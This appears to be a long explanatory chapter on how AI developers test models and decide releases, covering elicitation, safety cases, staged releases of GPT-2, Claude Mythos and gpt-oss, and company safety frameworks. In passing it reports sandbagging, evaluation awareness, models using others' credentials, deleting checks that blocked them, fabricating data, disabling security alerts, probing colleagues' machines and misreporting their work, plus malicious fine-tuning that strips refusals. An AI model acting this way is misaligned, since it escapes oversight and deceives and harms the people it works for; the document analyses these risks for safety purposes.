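Real use differs from testing, and running more of the same tests doesn't correct for the difference. Suppose 1% of the 10 million daily tasks take many hours, and the developer tests only short ones. The 3,000 clean trials then don't measure how often the model fails on long tasks. If it fails on a tenth of them, that is 10,000 failures a day. A random sample of 3,000 tasks would include about 30 long ones, and even if all 30 went well, the failure rate on long tasks could be almost 10%. The developer would do better to make long tasks a much larger share of its tests than they are of real use.

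Testers who want to know how well a safeguard resists deliberate misuse should report how much skill, time and money it took them to defeat it. The failure rate on ordinary requests is the wrong measure, because attackers search for requests that work. If one disguised request in 100,000 gets past a misuse classifier, an attacker who needs only one success can expect ten by using software to try a million such requests.

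### Why a model may do worse in use than in tests

To know whether a model is dangerous, a developer has to find out what a determined person could get it to do. Researchers call this *elicitation*. Elicitation is weak when a test doesn't bring out a model's full ability, perhaps because the testers gave poor instructions, withheld useful tools or allowed too few attempts. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one, but someone who can recognise a correct answer has an 88% chance of getting one within 20 attempts.

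*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, endorses the view that no small team can find every capability that internet users will find after release. It argues for setting capability thresholds low enough to allow for this. Such a safety margin helps, though nobody knows how large it should be. Developers can get some indication by checking whether scores stop rising as testers get more time and better tools. If scores are still rising when testing ends, they reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's capabilities.

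A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In April 2025, OpenAI's revised framework placed sandbagging among its "research categories", for which the company was still developing ways to measure the danger (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In 2024, Anthropic had sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developer could not rule out either a catastrophic ability or sandbagging. A low score is poor evidence that such a model is weak, so the developer has to show either that its safeguards would hold even if the model were strong or that the model has no tendency to deceive.

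A model could sandbag more easily if it could tell when it was being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, treats this as a limit of fixed tests. HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説*, reports that more capable models more often notice something unnatural in the test data or surroundings. If a model then guesses what the testers want and acts accordingly, the results no longer show how it will behave with customers.

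Suppose a model recognises four-fifths of 3,000 tests as tests and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. Only the other 600 show how it behaves when it believes the task is real. If it passes all 600, the bound on its failure rate is 0.5%, or up to 50,000 failures a day instead of the 10,000 calculated earlier. In practice the developer won't know exactly which tests the model recognised.

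OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level that blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. But a model may notice a test without writing anything about it, and training could accidentally lower the measured rate by teaching the model to stop mentioning its suspicions. The guidelines partly address this by having developers hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so the model has less incentive to tailor that reasoning to them.

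More realistic tests are another remedy. OpenAI also compares how different models behave in simulations built from anonymised real conversations. These should be harder to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, but past conversations can't include tasks that people will attempt only once a stronger model makes them possible.

Even a good test covers only the version the developer tested. Further post-training, a new tool or an adjustment to a classifier can change what the model does. After OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it kept tuning the new monitor to interrupt users less often. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but it had replayed the old incidents before making these later adjustments. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its model reports if post-training changes a model's capabilities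 or if new integrations raise the risk. Somebody must still judge whether a change was big enough to matter, ideally by rerunning the most important tests.

A developer can't assume that a newer model is at least as safe as the last one. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newer model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

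### Which faults should block a release

Thorough testing will almost always turn up some faults, so a developer that wants to release anything has to decide which of them are blocking deficiencies. That decision depends on how much harm a fault would do and how often it would occur, and the worse fault is often the one that testers are less likely to see. Suppose one fault damages a file in one task out of 1,000, costing $5 each time, and another wipes a company's database in one task out of 10 million, costing $2 million. At 10 million tasks a day, the common fault costs users $50,000 a day and the rare one $2 million. A run of 3,000 tests would probably find the first and almost certainly miss the second.

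Developers can look for rare faults with adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI's audits found, among other things, that models had used other people's credentials to complete a task, deleted checks that blocked them, and made up substitute data without telling the user. An audit can show that a model is capable of such behaviour but not how common it is in ordinary use. If the possible harm is severe, it seems sensible to withhold the model until the developer has some evidence that the fault is rare. If the harm is slight, the developer can reasonably release the model and count how often the fault occurs.

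A moderate fault can be enough to block release if its harm can't be undone. OpenAI's framework prioritizes capabilities whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions. The same reasoning applies to individual faults. A model that sometimes sends a bad email needs more caution than one that sometimes drafts one.

A developer may decide not to block a release because a safeguard outside the model compensates for the fault. Suppose a model answers one dangerous request in 100 and a classifier misses one dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. If the same disguise gets a request past both, the figure could be as high as one in 100, in which case the classifier adds nothing. The developer therefore has to test the safeguard on the requests that defeat the model. It should also check whether the model can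 disable the safeguard. An agent at OpenAI turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to include notifications from the monitoring system.

Severity ratings depend heavily on the person doing the grading. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's misbehaviour, it judged some of the actions to be of low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, without success, to get into some belonging to other employees, for no good reason. Neither action caused serious damage, but a model with the same habits might succeed another time and do real harm.

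Zvi Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that an attempt should count as a misalignment incident even if something prevents it or the model gives up. This is the better rule for deciding whether to release a model, because the result of an attempt depends partly on luck and on the surroundings, and both will vary once customers have the model. The amount of actual damage still helps in deciding how urgently to respond to an incident.

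The grading means little if a manager with a launch date can change it without explanation. In OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership can accept or reject them under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal and then external deployment, but only that the advisory group "may" review the findings. Mowshowitz wants many people at different levels to have a veto, including the board and members of the technical staff. Giving more people a veto increases the chance of stopping harmless releases as well as bad ones. A company could limit that drawback by letting any reviewer mark a fault as blocking but requiring a written reason, signed by a named executive, to downgrade it.

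### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has to state a claim, argue for it, supply evidence and address the doubts. Suppose the developer of Model K, the invented model from earlier that turned out to be highly capable in chemistry, has strengthened the safeguards and wants to release it.

The *claim* might be that offering this version of Model K on the company's website, with these safeguards, has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty disaster. A case for that claim doesn't justify publishing the weights, adding a tool that orders chemicals, or releasing Model K's successor.

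The *argument* explains why the claim should be true. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers of current systems could argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous models, they could argue that safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to do catastrophic harm. Model K's developer can't argue that the model is too weak, and it is worried about human attackers, so it has to rely on safeguards. It might estimate that 20 people a year will make a serious attempt, that one in 20 of them will get past the safeguards, and that one in 10,000 of those will cause a disaster that they couldn't have caused without the model. Multiplying these estimates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster each year.

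The *evidence* has to support each step. The first number has to come from crime and intelligence data. Tests can help with the second by measuring how often skilled attackers defeat the safeguards. The third has to come from experts' judgment about what else an attacker would need. If all three estimates are three times too low, the risk is 27 times higher than calculated, or about 1 in 370. Setting out the argument doesn't make the estimates more accurate, but it helps critics see which ones to check.

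The *doubts* are reasons the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound. An obvious one is that the 20 attackers may not work alone. If one publishes a method that works, all 20 could get past the safeguards, which would raise the risk to 1 in 500. The developer could answer this doubt by showing that it would detect a shared method and block it within hours. If it has no good answer, it should lower its confidence, change the safeguards or keep the model in-house.

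An assessment by Apollo Research shows how the claims in a safety analysis can fit together. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo, one of the outside evaluators OpenAI brought in during November, is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developer. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded such subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The record of internal use matters because a model that recognises tests could pass them while still being willing to subvert. But a clean record proves little unless monitors would have noticed an attempt, so the case loses much of its support if the reasoning can't be detected.

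OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI asks for written dissents, including "pre-mortems", in which people assume that a project has failed and try to explain why. It also asks for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

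The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover training and not internal or external deployment. A safety case for training can't simply be reused for a release, because during training OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes, which are sealed computer environments without live internet access. Customers need a model that can reach their files, their software and often the internet. Once a model leaves the sandbox, the safety case has to depend much more on the model's alignment and on controls in the product, and the evidence for these may be weaker.

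### Can a developer judge its own case?

A company that writes its own safety case has a financial incentive to find its model safe, because it loses money each week the release is delayed. It also chooses the claim, selects the evidence and decides when it has answered a doubt. This can produce a bad case even if nobody lies. Staff who expect a model to pass may look harder for mistakes in a worrying result than in a reassuring one.

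David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework and has since left, thinks the problem is broader than any particular rule. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep* quotes him as saying the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes is needed. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and layers of redundancy. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both accounts can be true, since a company can stop for the dangers it notices and still work too fast to notice others.

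One answer to the objection is that the developer has to write at least the first draft, because nobody else knows enough about the model. Without a safety case, the developer would still judge its own model, but critics would have much less to examine. This is a good reason to prefer a written case to an unexplained decision. It doesn't show that the case is right, and it has little force if the developer keeps the document private.

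A developer can also separate the people who write the case from those who attack it, and reward the attackers for finding a flaw. OpenAI goes some way towards this by requesting dissents, but the dissenters work for the company and may share its assumptions. Outside evaluators are less likely to share them, if they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions.

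The easiest protection is for the developer to write down, before testing starts, which results would refute its claim. Model K's developer could commit to withdrawing its safety case if any tester gets past the safeguards in under 40 hours of work. If a tester then does it in 30, the company can still release the model, but it can't claim it expected that result.

None of these measures deals with a danger that nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz worries about safety cases that work through a list of risks, and he doubts that OpenAI's guidelines, even if fully carried out, would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. His objection also applies to outside reviewers, who can miss dangers they have never seen. A developer can allow for unforeseen dangers by limiting its safety claims to fewer users and shorter periods, and by keeping the ability to withdraw the model if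 its safety case turns out to be wrong.

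## Releasing in stages instead of waiting

A developer that can't finish its safety analysis in the laboratory may let a few people use the model so that it can learn from what happens. In a *staged release*, the developer plans a series of increasingly wide releases, each depending on what it learned from the last. Unlike withholding, this gives some customers access before the analysis is done and treats their use as part of it. A staged release applies iterative deployment to a single model.

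Stages can also give other people time to prepare. If a model can find security flaws, releasing it to software companies a few months before the public lets them repair their products before attackers have the same tool. A developer that is using stages to learn about its model should widen access once it knows enough. If it is trying to give others a head start, it also needs to know how much of their preparation they have finished.

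### What a developer can widen

Developers can adjust at least four things between stages.

| What changes | Early stage | Later stage | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | A smaller, weaker version | The full model | How much dangerous ability each increase in size adds |
| Users | Vetted organisations | Anyone | Incidents so far, and whether the developer can detect and ban abusers |
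| Permitted tasks | Dangerous subjects blocked | Fewer blocks | How often skilled attackers get past the blocks |
| Form of access | The developer's own servers | Downloadable weights | What the model can do once attackers have removed every safeguard |

The evidence from one stage may not justify moving to the next. Suppose 50 vetted companies each give a model 400 tasks a day for 30 days, and it never fails seriously. By the formula for clean test runs, the model's rate of serious failure on tasks like these is probably below 1 in 200,000. But the companies weren't trying to misuse it, so the developer has learned almost nothing about how well the model's safeguards would stop criminals.

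Restricting the tasks a model will perform lets a developer release it to the public while withholding one dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities. The developer should also measure how often the restrictions block legitimate work, since a security engineer and an attacker may ask the same question.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, ordered from closed to open. The first is a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. The next four are staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an interface for other software, and downloadable weights. The last is a fully open system, whose developer also publishes the training data and other components. Moving towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control. Staged release fits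 awkwardly on this scale because it is a way of moving between levels, while the other five levels describe what outsiders can do with a model at a given time.

Solaiman also warns that users can share their logins, their screens or copies of the weights with people the developer never approved. In 2022 Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which ended the staged release whether or not the company had learned what it needed.

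### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it had built four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but at first it published only the smallest. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It published the larger versions over the next nine months.

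| 2019 | Version published | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First edition of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and code for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between stages, OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also worked with research groups at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute. Partners either signed a non-commercial agreement to use the model for research or got a secure interface to the larger versions.

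The Cornell research shows how one stage can inform the next. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions both scored around 75%, statistically similar to real *Times* articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. By this measure, publishing the largest version would add little to the danger from versions already public.

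The Middlebury researchers got less comforting results when they trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. The copies quickly learned to produce text reflecting each ideology, and the extra training made that text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy on a test in which half the samples were machine-written. Its flags would be less reliable where machine-written text is rarer. Suppose the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text, and one post in 100 on a website is machine-written. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong.

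OpenAI found people discussing misuse online, but no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry it out. These discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that watching public forums reveals little about governments or sophisticated criminals, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. It is also impossible to tell from the nine quiet months whether the caution worked or was unnecessary.

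Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, who had built a similar generator, GROVER, argued that developers should release such models to help defenders, because GROVER was good at detecting its own text. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits for defence, but it later found that a detector built from a model that doesn't generate text did better than one built from a GPT-2 model of the same capacity, which partly contradicted GROVER's results. Defenders could also train detectors on the sample outputs OpenAI published in May, which included text from the versions it was still withholding.

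OpenAI couldn't stop others from building models like GPT-2. Researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2, but decided against publishing after talking to other researchers. OpenAI conceded that once it had described the model and released a smaller version, secrecy was no longer a valid strategy. It had also largely been unable to learn how far other replication efforts had progressed, so it set its release schedule without knowing how long the delay could last.

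The choice of examiners was another weakness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends outside audits during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access. Testers who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. A board would also be more likely to pick people who would use the model in ways the developer hadn't thought of.

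A more cynical criticism is that a company advertises a model's power by warning of its danger. Gizmodo raised this suspicion again in April 2026, citing GPT-2, when Anthropic announced it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had more specific reasons for caution than OpenAI had in 2019. thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI "did not know what they had", whereas Mythos Preview would have given any customer a supply of *zero-day exploits*, attacks that use software flaws the makers don't yet know about. Nolan (2026) reported on launch day, 7 April, that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the model. It was using its own judgment, so outsiders had no rule for predicting when the restriction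 would end.

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

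This was partly a head start and partly an experiment. Anthropic said in the model's system card that it would use the card's findings to inform the release of later Claude models and their safeguards.

Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced the model. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. The Next Web added that they had apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models, and that they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) reported that one member's work for an outside contractor helped the group get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's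 systems. All these accounts depend on Bloomberg's reporting, but the demonstration makes the central claim fairly credible.

These people were using a hosted model, so Anthropic could still cut them off, which Stability AI could not do after its leak. But attackers with the same access could have found exploits before being noticed. The risk grows with the number of partners, as OpenAI had pointed out in its GPT-2 report. Anthropic soon went from about 50 organisations to about 200. If we assume, for illustration, that each organisation independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given month, that expansion would raise the monthly chance of at least one leak from about 22% to about 63%.

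Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced roughly 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people.

The first partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. This is the best evidence against the charge that Anthropic was merely advertising, although the company published the figure itself. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. Many partners were also using the model to write repairs. The number of flaws they had repaired would be a better guide than the number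 found to when defenders were ready for a wider release.

Their head start was also limited. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced defensive tools. Project Glasswing had reached at most about 0.1% of those organisations.

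In the June announcement, Anthropic said that general release would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Later that month, it launched two successors, restricting Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and releasing Claude Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the launch, notes that Anthropic called these precautions imperfect.

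Anthropic had started to sell its models' underlying abilities in two forms, though it hadn't concluded that those abilities were safe for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the Fable models block or limit performance in risky areas, and that the latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. In late November, Mythos 5.2 was still available only to vetted security teams and life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps these users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

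This is a sensible way to divide access, but it makes the public release depend heavily on the safeguards. Anthropic effectively admitted this when it tied its November release hold to better misuse classifiers. The decision to release Fable 5 is also difficult to judge because its June announcement gave no measurable standard for "highly robust". Outsiders couldn't tell whether the new safeguards had met the company's standard or the company had settled for less.

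### Open weights, the stage nobody can reverse

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't learn from early users and then withdraw it. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight model since GPT-2, and delayed the release twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that chief executive Sam Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to unexpected research progress. In July he announced a second delay, with no new date, for further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

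The second delay lasted about three and a half weeks. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The release had a small private stage, in which OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake to learn how organisations might use the model, but the next stage made it permanently available to everyone.

OpenAI therefore tried to do what attackers would do, before they had the chance. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", which means training a model further to make it as dangerous as possible. The paper assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

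The researchers began by rewarding the larger gpt-oss model for answering dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with access to a command line and the web.

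The biology training made a large difference. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking training achieved little. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level challenges would take 367 attempts at each one. That might suit someone searching public code for flaws, but it would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

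Overall, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues also found that an existing open model usually scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little biological risk.

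The study is a much better test of open weights than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But it can't establish the worst case, because the researchers had little training data, used fairly simple tools, and didn't restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Attackers can also use methods invented after August 2025. On the other hand, the study may overstate how much risk the release would add, since the team didn't retrain the competing open models and so probably underestimated how dangerous those already were.

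The paper acknowledges that judging each release by its marginal risk can also let risk build up, because each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little even when a series of such releases adds a great deal. If every new open model were 3% more capable than the best one before it, capability would double after about 24 releases. A developer that can't take a model back therefore also needs a fixed limit on how dangerous the model may be.

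OpenAI had such a limit in its "High" threshold, but outsiders couldn't inspect it properly. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine of them. METR thought the company had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. But when METR asked for clear criteria for "High", OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, and did not share them. Readers can see that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the "High" threshold.

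The review was also narrow. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR didn't judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between drafts of the study, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

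### Conditions for moving forward and back

Restricting first access doesn't by itself make a release staged. Google restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model in September 2026, much as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. A developer might do this because it is studying the risks, is short of computing power, or wants to favour its best customers. To tell which, outsiders need to know what has to happen before more people get access.

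The developer of Model K, the hypothetical model that is highly capable in chemistry, could first release it to 20 vetted laboratories for eight weeks. It could promise to admit 500 more only if its staff have investigated every misuse alert within a day and hired attackers, given 40 hours each, fail to get past the safeguards. If an attacker succeeded in the seventh week, the developer would delay the second stage, whereas a schedule based only on dates would admit the 500 anyway.

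Neither real case fully passes this test. OpenAI said in 2019 that misuse of GPT-2 would affect the timing of its later decisions, but it did not name a result that would stop the next stage. To its credit, it did use the results between stages. Anthropic named the kind of safeguard it needed for a general release but did not say how it would measure one.

A developer also has to be willing to restrict access again after expanding it. If an attacker gets past Model K's safeguards after the 500 laboratories have joined, its developer should be ready to return to the original 20 or shut off access altogether. This is technically feasible for a hosted model. After the June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Without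 a government order, a company would have to choose to disappoint paying customers, and every new stage adds more of them. The developer should put its right to withdraw the model, and the results that would trigger a withdrawal, in the first customers' contracts.

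## Company frameworks that tie release to test results

A contract like the one for Model K binds a developer for a single model. A *safety framework* is a set of rules that a developer publishes for all its models, usually before it knows what the next one can do. The rules set out which test results call for which safeguards or decisions. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

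In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework defining the risks it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below thresholds it set itself. This is a risk-limit rule, but the commitments are voluntary. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress the following February, citing the Preparedness Framework it had already published.

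METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the company has suitable safeguards. Other common elements cover elicitation, the timing of tests, internal and external oversight, and revisions to the policy. METR also notes that each policy takes its own approach, so two companies can both claim to have a framework while promising different things.

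### From a named danger to a decision

A company first lists the dangers it will track, and only those dangers can lead it to withhold a model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. The measurability requirement is practical, but it excludes any severe danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

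The company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model could remove existing obstacles to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ways of causing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, though OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems that means. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

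Small differences in wording can greatly change a threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves, or only doubling researchers' productivity. If researchers' work accounts for half of progress and extra computing power for the other half, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by 50 percent. A model that did this would cross the threshold on the second reading but not on the first. In its next revision, Anthropic (2026) chose the first reading and said it had always meant this.

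Some frameworks require a company to act when its tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold applies to any model that can break into at least half of all well-protected systems, and a new model breaks into three out of ten. A model that could break into exactly half would break into three or fewer about 17 percent of the time, so the company can't rule out that the new model has crossed the threshold, and restrictions apply. If the model instead breaks into 12 out of 40, the chance of a result that low falls below 1 percent, and the company can reasonably lift the restrictions. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the first result would not have led to restrictions.

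If the model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the company must put the matching safeguards in place. OpenAI requires them before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not quantify this standard. Finally, a person or body with authority decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make this decision.

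A framework constrains a company most at the step where test results determine whether it may release a model. For example, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next capability threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold and Anthropic had both installed the stronger safeguards and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones. An executive who wanted to launch a model without the required safeguards would have had to break the rule or change it. But the company still judged for itself how capable the model was and whether the safeguards met the standard, and a company under pressure can follow every rule and still reach the conclusion it wants.

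### What five companies have promised

The table compares five companies' rules. Three of the entries describe frameworks published in 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

| Company and version | What triggers a hold | Internal use | Who decides | Who can check or overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026, revised to 3.4 in July) | Promises a delay only when it has a significant lead over rivals | Through reports on risk | Company leadership | A trust can order outside reviews |
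| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability without sufficient safeguards | Yes, at the Critical level | Leadership, advised by an internal group | A board committee oversees |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | A "critical capability level" without an approved safety case | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Internal governance bodies | Nobody outside the company |
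| Meta (February 2025) | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" | Yes, at the critical level | Senior leadership | Nobody outside the company |
| xAI (August 2025) | Failing numerical limits on harmful answers and dishonesty | The limits concern deployed systems | Company management | Nobody outside the company |

Only xAI's triggers are numbers that an outsider could check without interpreting vague terms. The company would accept a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and lied in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test called MASK. These limits are clear but lax. If a model answers 5 percent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. A vague rule applied by a careful company can therefore offer more protection than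 a precise one.

Meta's rule compares a model with what attackers already have. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the same model could be critical one year and acceptable the next, once similar models exist. As with any rule based on marginal risk, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

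In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities. Following this policy proved harder than it had expected. In a review after the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of other tests. The policy also required testing to leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish that margin.

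Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk. It began tracking gaps in elicitation systematically, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Each change has a sensible explanation, and Anthropic may well be right that rushed tests are worse. But outsiders can rely less on a rule if the company is likely to relax it after failing to meet it.

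A revision in May 2025 raised the same difficulty. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects the weights of more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had made an exception only for insiders working for a highly capable state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Promising protection against a skilled employee may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic should have said so before it had a model waiting for approval.

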